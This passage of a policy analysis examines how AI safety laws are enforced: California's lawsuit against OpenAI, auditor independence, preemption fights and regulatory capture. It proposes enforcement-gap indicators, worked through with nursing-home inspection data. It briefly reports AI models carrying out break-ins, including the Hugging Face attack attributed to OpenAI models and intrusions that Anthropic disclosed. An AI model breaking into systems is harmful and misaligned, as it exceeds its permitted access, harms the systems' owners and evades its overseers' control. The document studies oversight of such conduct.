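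The maximum penalties would total a modest $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, though a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Bonta's other requests matter more. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits from the practices he challenges, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

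OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major developer had identified. The objection has some force, since Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both companies (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If he never acts on Anthropic, he should be able to explain why, and the seriousness and number of OpenAI's incidents might be the reason. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

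Other states have also turned to general law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT users, filing in separate state courts but with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

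These cases support part of Dickinson's argument that general law is the safer instrument, because general law reached conduct that the specialised statute missed. But general law acts mostly after something has gone wrong, and a claim about misleading statements requires the company to have made such statements. A developer that had promised nothing about its test environments would face only the other claims. This kind of enforcement therefore gives lawyers a reason to advise silence, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to make some disclosures.

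### Who hires the auditors

Several states have added outside auditors to make up for the lack of checking. The Gujarat trial suggests that, in each arrangement, it matters who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can end the relationship.

California adopted two AI safety laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). AI Central reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills the day before Newsom signed the two that created the auditing framework.

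Neither law appears to require developers to undergo audits. In November, an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory. It also recommended that the state license auditors, have the power to revoke their licences, and consider assigning them to developers instead of letting developers hire them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* (2026). Until the legislature acts, the developer chooses and pays any auditor, and can hire a different one next time.

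Gillian Hadfield, a member of the panel, had proposed with Clark a market in which developers choose among licensed private regulators. If the state made the assignments instead, developers would lose that choice, and California would be closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

Auditors can depend on developers for access to models as well as for payment. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it still needs access to their models. A common pool of fees would not provide that access, so the state would have to guarantee it as well.

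The panel also proposed a surcharge on companies' audit fees to fund a public computing service. This would make auditing more expensive, and if developers can decide how much to buy, some will buy less.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Yearly compliance audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). This gives auditors time to train but leaves developers without these audits for two years. If each developer hires and pays its own auditor, the Illinois auditors will have the same incentives that produced false reports in Gujarat. State backchecks would be the cheapest safeguard to add before 2028.

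An auditor checking only whether a developer followed its own framework would have had to decide what the disputed clause meant in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, and the auditor's client would have been the developer that wrote the clause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report. It does not require an outside auditor. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, campaigned against the congressional bid of Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, welcomed the act when the governor agreed to it. Gordon and Hafer argue that other officials can infer from this kind of spending that being strict may bring political opposition, even if the company never mentions it.

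*The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a lawyer's commentary that draws on reporting by Politico, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as both lobbying hard for state AI laws, but for opposite kinds. This competition may give legislators better information than a united industry would, since each company has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's proposals.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force. Each company presumably selects and pays its own auditor and can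 replace it, and the board committee is the only body with a formal reason to object. Signatories also fully supported the White House commitments of 2023, but the public evidence that they kept them was patchy.

### The federal inquiry and the attempts to block state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act without a new statute. Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026), and Axios wrote that it had been under way for weeks (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, September 2026). An inquiry is an early step. The agency's main tool against a careless developer would be its ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which resembles the law Bonta is using.

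Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025 (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). That autumn, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, and California Attorney General Bonta also opposed that inquiry (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

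*Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the federal opposition to concern that overregulation would chill AI development. Companies encouraged that concern. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to shield developers from state rules, although by 2026 it was presenting state laws as a foundation for a national standard. Carpenter's test would require showing that such requests changed the minds of officials, but the administration had campaigned on lighter regulation, so its officials probably already held that view.

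None of these attempts has displaced SB 53, but they may still have affected it, since a state office that expects to lose its powers has little reason to build an expensive reporting system or hire specialists. Bonta's office nonetheless announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

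Congress may yet pass a federal law. Members of both parties have proposed compulsory audits and incident reports, and the Democrats won large majorities in November 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, and he expects a bill with that much support to be considerably weaker. A weak federal law that also cancelled state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

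### Does the lawsuit count against capture?

California has a strong financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public and asking a judge to control how it tests its models. The lawsuit is good evidence that OpenAI had not captured his office by November 2026.

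Bonta's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack is weaker evidence about his office's earlier conduct. In October 2025, about nine months before the attack, he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico). He therefore already had a way to ask about OpenAI's safeguards. Whether his office used it before July is unknown, but records of its requests to the committee would show this.

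The timing fits Peltzman's prediction that regulators tighten enforcement after an accident, when the public is watching. The Hugging Face attack was famous, so suing was likely to be popular. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation was technical and nobody had suffered visible harm, so letting it lapse would have carried little political risk for an elected official. An attorney general who cared only about safety might have made the same two choices, since an actual break-in is more urgent than a dispute about wording. Routine cases, such as a missing risk summary or a framework that a developer revised without a justification, will be more informative.

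The suit also provides no information about the other public bodies involved. The legislature dropped the audits after companies lobbied, and the Office of Emergency Services read the incident definition narrowly. The legislature's decision is a more plausible case of capture than the office's reading.

Staff movements give some reason for caution about the future. *Trust but Verify* considered how California should apply the law. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and now helps to administer that law. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI; both companies must obey the law. Such moves are natural in a field with few experts, and nobody has alleged any favour. But cultural capture can occur without favours, and if it did, it would probably show in the office's future guidance on what counts as an incident.

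## Indicators of a gap between a standard and its enforcement

A government can have excellent AI rules on paper and hardly enforce them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the official AI policies of seven countries and the EU provision by provision, and states that its method does not estimate enforcement success. Estimating that requires numbers from each step of enforcement, from which companies escape a rule to whether anything changes after a penalty. No single number proves capture, but several together can show where a standard loses force and therefore which decisions an investigator should examine.

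Audit offices already collect several numerical indicators of this gap for American nursing homes. State inspectors, under contract with the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), visit most of the country's roughly 15,600 homes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the health department's inspector general have repeatedly examined the inspectors' work. Like an AI authority, the inspectors must judge whether a company's conduct is good enough, partly from the company's own records.

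### Interpretation

Where companies must apply to be excused from a rule, the authority's register of decisions yields an exemption rate:

exemption rate = exemptions granted ÷ applications decided

A jump in the share of exemption applications approved, from 40% one year to 90% the next, would suggest that officials had begun to read the rule more loosely, unless the kind of applicant had changed. The approval rate is useless where companies exempt themselves, as they essentially can under New York City's hiring law, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, because there would be no applications to count. An auditor would instead have to draw a random sample of employers, determine which of them the law covers, and count how many of those had declared themselves exempt.

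Where the law enforces a developer's own safety framework, the developer can change the standard itself, so the useful number is about thresholds:

loosening rate = thresholds loosened after a model came close ÷ thresholds that a model came close to

One indicator is that developers loosen thresholds more often after models come close to them. The analyst needs to define "close" beforehand, for example as a test score above 80% of the threshold, and can then compare dated versions of the frameworks with published test results. Suppose developers loosened 6 of 10 thresholds after models came close to them, but only 3 of 30 that no model had approached. The difference between 60% and 10% would suggest that the test results prompted the changes.

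Honest corrections of badly placed thresholds could produce the same difference. A developer can also keep its rate at zero by setting thresholds so high that no model approaches them.

### Checking

An authority's inspection files show how much of the checking relies on the company's word:

company-data share = checks that rest only on company-supplied data ÷ all checks

Raw logs from tests that an official can rerun are much better evidence than a summary, although both count as company-supplied. An authority can also lower the company-supplied share by adding a trivial measurement of its own to each file.

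More self-reporting does not necessarily mean better checking. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the audit noted that New York City relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The record shows that agencies reported more tools, but not how many they left out.

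Budget documents and a list of covered companies give a staffing ratio:

staffing ratio = technical staff who check compliance ÷ regulated companies

The ratio of enforcement staff to developers should count only filled posts and give new staff less weight. In GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009), nearly three-quarters of the directors of state inspection agencies reported that they were always or frequently short of staff. Nearly two-thirds said that inexperience at least sometimes led inspectors to miss problems or rate them too mildly. Even with these adjustments, the ratio treats a developer with one small model the same as a developer with ten large ones.

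### Detection

Two related numbers measure how many breaches the authority misses. Both need a second check by somebody independent:

detection ratio = breaches the authority found ÷ breaches an independent check estimates to exist

overturn rate = passes that a backcheck reverses ÷ passes backchecked

The overturn rate is easier to obtain, because the backcheckers only have to visit companies that passed. But it depends on how many companies break the rule as well as on how good the inspectors are. If 2 of 100 companies break a rule and the inspectors catch neither, backchecking all 100 would give an overturn rate of only 2%, even though the detection ratio is zero.

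The detection ratio depends on which reading of the standard the backcheckers use. In the earlier hypothetical case, the authority found 10 breaches. There were 30 under its own guidance and 60 under the legislators' understanding of the rule, so its detection ratio is either 33% or 17%. Backcheckers who follow the guidance will miss the 30 breaches lost at the interpretation step.

Where nobody has done backchecks, statisticians can try to infer undetected violations from differences between inspectors. If one inspector regularly reports more violations than another at similar sites, the second is probably missing some. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) applied models that allow for undetected violations to more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections, and studied how detection rates varied among inspectors. This method needs many inspections and,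 like the comparison of bank examiners, misses violations that every inspector overlooks.

### Decision, sanction and correction

Once someone has alleged a breach, the first thing to measure is delay:

time to action = date of the authority's first formal step − date of the allegation

An authority's average response time is misleading if it leaves out open cases. Suppose an authority receives 10 allegations, acts on 4 within three months and has done nothing about the other 6 after two years. The average for those 4 is three months at most. A better measure is the share of all allegations it acted on within a fixed period, such as six months, which is 40% here. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Should Take Further Action To Address States With Poor Performance* (2022) cites earlier findings of this type, in which states investigated about 15% of the most urgent nursing-home complaints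 late. A state could improve that figure by classifying fewer complaints as urgent.

The next number measures what follows when the authority has established a breach:

sanction conversion rate = binding orders and penalties ÷ established breaches

A low rate of formal action on established breaches is not always bad. A developer that fixes a fault within a week of a phone call from the authority may protect the public better than one that fights an order for two years. The authority also controls the rate's denominator, since it decides when a breach is established.

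Size matters as well as frequency:

penalty ratio = penalty the company finally pays ÷ the company's gain from the breach

Under Becker's condition, if a firm has a 5% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain from a breach to deter it. An authority could estimate the gain from internal planning documents that show how much a skipped test would have cost and how much revenue an earlier release brought in.

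A penalty should be measured after subtracting any later concession. CMS sometimes fined states for inspecting nursing homes late, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS frequently offset the fines with one-time funding adjustments.

Two more numbers cover the last step, correction:

verified correction rate = breaches that a later check confirmed as corrected ÷ established breaches

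incident rate after approval = companies with a serious incident within a year of being judged compliant ÷ companies judged compliant

Regulators often fail to verify that violations have been corrected. The inspector general's earlier audits of nine states found that seven did not always check whether nursing homes had corrected the problems inspectors recorded. An AI developer may appear to correct a breach by withdrawing an old model while using the same procedure for the next one.

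The incident rate at approved companies is informative only when compared with the rate at companies that failed or were never checked. Inspectors passed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the same month as the blowout, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate. Serious incidents are also rare. If each of 40 approved companies has a 2% chance of one in a year, the expected number is 0.8, so a year without any would be almost no evidence that the checks work. Near misses are more frequent, but counting them makes companies that report honestly look worse than those that hide them.

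### A worked example with sampling error

Suppose a regulator reviews 40 developers against one requirement and finds 1 in breach. Independent reviewers then re-check 20 of the 40, chosen at random, and find 8 in breach. If the sample is typical, 40% of all the developers are in breach, which makes about 16:

detection ratio = 1 ÷ (40 × 8/20) = 1/16 ≈ 6%

The total of 16 developers in breach is an estimate, because a different random sample of 20 might have included more or fewer of them. A statistician finds the plausible range by calculating, for each possible total, how often a random sample would give a result as extreme as 8, and discarding every total for which that chance is below 2.5%. Totals of 9 and 24 are both discarded, because a sample of 20 from the 40 developers would include 8 or more of the 9 in breach, or 8 or fewer of the 24, only about 1% of the time. The remaining range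 is 10 to 23 (a 95% confidence interval). The detection ratio is therefore between about 4% and 10%, and the regulator missed most of the breaches throughout that range.

With a smaller sample, the estimate would be much less precise. If the reviewers had checked 5 developers and found 2 in breach, the estimate would still be 16, but the plausible range would be 3 to 33, and the detection ratio could be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

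The reviewers can also be wrong. If 2 of their 8 findings were mistaken, the estimated total would fall to 12 and the ratio would rise to about 8%. To estimate what they missed, a second team could check the same 20 developers without seeing the first team's results. Suppose it finds 6 in breach, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team caught half of the first team's 8, so it presumably catches about half of all breaches. Its 6 findings would then imply 12 breaches in the sample, including 2 that both teams missed. Scaled up to 40 developers, the total becomes 24 and the detection ratio about 4%. This assumes that the breaches one team finds are no easier for the other team to find. If both tend to find the obvious breaches and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher.

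### Re-inspections of nursing homes

CMS has used a form of backcheck on its state inspectors for years. A federal team inspects a nursing home after a state team has, usually 10 to 30 working days later, with a similar number of staff and at least half of the same residents in its sample. For each problem the state did not record, the federal inspectors decide whether it existed during the state's visit and whether the state should have recorded it. This step avoids blaming state inspectors for problems that arose after their visit, such as a resident falling ill.

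GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) analysed 1,139 federal re-inspections of homes that state teams had already inspected, from the fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them (14%), the federal team found at least one serious deficiency that the state team had missed, meaning one that harmed a resident or created a risk of death or serious injury. In 69%, it found milder deficiencies that the state team had missed.

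The 14% is a share of all 1,139 homes, so it does not show what share of the serious problems state inspectors found. If 322 of the homes had a serious deficiency, the inspectors missed one at half of them, but nobody knows how many homes actually had one. GAO also warned that CMS had not chosen the homes at random, so the percentage does not apply to homes in general.

Re-inspections found missed serious deficiencies in 5 of 14 homes in South Dakota and none of 14 in Maine, but these samples are too small to estimate either state's rate precisely. Even if the homes had been chosen at random, South Dakota's true rate could have been anywhere from about 13% to 65%, and Maine's as high as 23%.

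Poor record-keeping also distorted the measure of how often state inspectors understated serious problems. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) reports that CMS did not know that a considerable number of re-inspections were missing from its database. The database also missed cases in which a state team had noticed a problem but rated it too mildly. After GAO staff read the federal inspectors' comments, the share of re-inspections with an understated serious problem rose from about 15% to 16%.

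CMS's scorecard for state agencies includes a composite score, based on re-inspections, for how well they identify deficiencies. The pass mark is 90%. The scorecard also tracks findings that states remove or downgrade after a nursing home disputes them, which is useful for detecting enforcement that weakens after a breach is recorded. According to GAO, states deleted 20% of disputed findings in fiscal year 2007, and four states deleted at least 40%.

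The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has not always acted on the poor performance it measured in the state agencies that inspect nursing homes. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 28 of 52 agencies (counting Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia) had missed the same target for at least three years in a row between 2015 and 2018. CMS consistently required a written plan for improvement, but 10% of the plans were missing from its files and many others lacked detail. It rarely imposed formal sanctions and had never begun to end an agreement with a state. CMS told the auditors that it had few practical options in some states, which is plausible because the homes still have to be inspected.

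### Why few sanctions can mean good compliance

The number of penalties alone does not show how well a standard is enforced. Two regulators might each supervise 100 companies and penalise 2 in a year, although 3 companies broke the rule in one country and 50 did in the other. Only an independent check of the companies that were not penalised would reveal this difference. A regulator may even issue no penalties because every company believes its threats and complies.

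Auditors can use re-inspections to help judge whether a fall in recorded violations reflects better compliance or more lenient inspectors. For example, GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* found that the share of homes with recorded serious deficiencies had fallen from 29% to 20% by early 2002. Re-inspections had also produced fewer discrepancies between federal and state findings, so GAO judged the decline "potentially real".

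GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reports that discrepancies rose again between 2002 and 2004. In five large states where recorded serious deficiencies had dropped significantly, between 8% and 33% of re-inspections found serious problems that the state teams had missed. The share of homes with recorded serious deficiencies ranged from about 6% in one state to about 54% in another, a difference too large to attribute to the homes alone without strong evidence.

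### Separating capture from incapacity

A low detection ratio or conversion rate may be the result of industry influence, a staff shortage or both. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the leniency is uniform or concentrated on companies with ties to the authority. Lobbying registers supply some of the ties, and staff records supply others:

movement rate = staff who left for regulated companies or their advisers ÷ all staff who left

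A similar rate can be calculated for new recruits. The rate may be high only because few employers need such specialists, or low because some officials first spend a year at a law firm that works for the developers. It is therefore most useful for separating companies with ties from those without.

Lobbying data are fairly accessible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) collects 1,233 policy instruments, drawing on lobbying disclosures, company filings and other public records. It tests predictions about which measures pass and whom they affect, so it could supply the list of ties but not the enforcement results to compare with them.

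Suppose an authority has established 80 breaches of similar seriousness, half at companies that hire its staff or lobby heavily and half at other companies. If it sanctions 10 of the 40 in each group, the leniency is uniform, as a shortage of lawyers would produce. If it sanctions 4 of the 40 at connected companies and 16 of the 40 at others, chance is an unlikely explanation. But connected companies are often large, and large companies have better lawyers, so an authority might avoid sanctioning them out of caution rather than favoritism. Outside reviewers could check whether the cases themselves explain the difference by reading the files with the company names removed and recommending a response. If they recommend sanctions equally often in both groups, neither the seriousness of the cases nor the strength of the evidence explains the difference.

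An authority that is equally lenient with every company may still be captured, since a small industry may have influenced all of the authority's decisions or lobbied against its budget.

A change in working conditions can be more revealing, and three kinds are worth looking for:

- When outside examiners take over some of the cases, as state and federal bank examiners do in turn, incapacity predicts that they will find more breaches everywhere. Capture of particular decisions predicts that the increase will be largest at the companies with ties.
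- When somebody else pays the auditor, the auditor's skill stays the same. If the same firm then reports more breaches, as in Gujarat, its earlier silence was a matter of incentives.
- When the budget grows, an authority that only lacked money should do more at every step. Suppose its checks rise from 40 to 60 and its established breaches from 8 to 12. If sanctions rise from 2 to 3, money was probably the constraint. If they stay at 2, something else is holding back the decision to act.

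These signs are weaker evidence when several conditions change at once. A regulator often gets a new budget and a new director together, and companies may start behaving better after a scandal, before any new examiner visits them.

GAO's 2009 report tried to separate the causes using answers from 2,340 inspectors and 50 directors of state agencies. Staff shortages were widespread, while industry pressure was concentrated in a few places. Directors from 12 states reported pressure from nursing homes, the industry or legislators, and 7 of them said it at least sometimes led to understated findings. About 20% of inspectors nationwide said their agency had some practice of not recording certain problems, but in five states more than 40% did.

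Evidence from individual states comes closer to what Carpenter's test requires. Officials in one state said that industry groups had threatened to seek a law moving the agency to another department, and to block its director's confirmation, if serious findings increased. The same state abandoned an inspection because of pressure from a nursing home and asked CMS to finish it. Six weeks later, a federal team found many of the problems that the state's inspectors had already identified, so an inability to find problems does not explain why the state stopped.

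Elsewhere, capture and overwork are hard to tell apart. Some inspectors said that workload influenced what they recorded, and rating a problem as milder spares an agency a return visit, so an overworked agency may be as lenient with homes as a captured one. The questionnaire responses are also incomplete, most obviously in Pennsylvania, where the state agency told its inspectors not to respond.

### How authorities and companies can game the numbers

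Publishing an indicator gives people a reason to improve the number by the easiest route. Suppose 40 breaches exist, and an authority establishes 20 of them and sanctions 4, a conversion rate of 20%. If it stops recording the 12 mildest breaches, the rate rises to 4 out of 8, or 50%, without any additional sanctions. But its detection ratio falls from 50% to 20%, because it now establishes only 8 of the 40 breaches. Authorities should therefore publish both figures, along with the counts behind them, so that raising the conversion rate by recording fewer breaches visibly lowers the detection ratio.

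In January 2000, CMS began requiring immediate sanctions for nursing homes with serious deficiencies in successive inspections. Findings of harm to individual residents then fell from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000. GAO suggested that some states might have avoided recording deficiencies that would lead to enforcement, but homes may also have improved in response to the threat. Because stricter sanctions can lead to either underreporting or real improvement, independent re-inspections are worth continuing while such sanctions are introduced.

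Other indicators have similar weaknesses. An authority can time a case from its formal opening instead of from when the allegation arrives, or announce a large fine and settle for less on appeal. It can warn companies before a backcheck, or choose backcheckers who want its future business. Companies can classify an incident as a planned test.

The body that sets the indicators can also suspend them. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that CMS suspended or put on hold 4 of its 12 nursing-home measures at some point between 2015 and 2018. Three of these were on hold for a year so that inspectors could get used to a new procedure. The reason was fair, but the hold removed the figures for the period in which inspectors' strictness was most likely to change. Running the old and new procedures side by side in a few homes would have preserved a comparison between the two.

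### What anyone could calculate in December 2026

For AI rules, most of the indicators lack either a numerator or a denominator. The table describes the situation under the EU's rules on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York City's hiring law.

| Indicator | Can outsiders calculate it? | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption rate | No | Companies usually decide first whether a rule covers them, and no authority publishes a register of rulings on scope. |
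| Loosening rate | Partly | Some developers, including Anthropic, keep old framework versions online. Many frameworks have no clear thresholds to compare with test results. |
| Company-data share | Roughly, for the EU | Every formal step that the Commission had announced was a request for information, so the known share is 100%. Its informal checks are not public. |
| Staffing ratio | Partly, for the EU | The AI Office had 72 people in its two most relevant teams in July. Nobody has published the number of companies covered. |
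| Detection ratio | Only for New York City | The city found 1 problem at 32 companies where state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches, which gives about 6% if all 17 are real. |
| Overturn rate | No | The New York auditors' published total counts breaches, not companies. Nobody has backchecked a regulator's review of a leading AI developer. |
| Time to action | Yes, for public allegations | California sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack. It had taken no public action on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation after ten months. |
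| Sanction conversion rate | No | No authority had established a breach by a leading developer, so the rate is zero divided by zero. |
| Penalty ratio | No | The maximum fines are public, but the companies' gains are not. |
| Verified correction rate | No | Without established breaches, there is nothing to verify. |
| Incident rate after approval | No | No authority publishes which developers it has judged compliant, and California keeps incident reports confidential. |
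| Movement rate | Partly | Some moves appear in the press and on career profiles, but no authority publishes totals. |

Authorities could fill several of these gaps from their own files by publishing how many companies each rule covers, how many allegations they received and when, and how many breaches they established. These totals would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Measuring the detection ratio would take new work because someone independent has to repeat the checks. So few companies build the most advanced models that the independent checkers could examine all of them. This would remove sampling error, but not disagreements about what counts as a breach.
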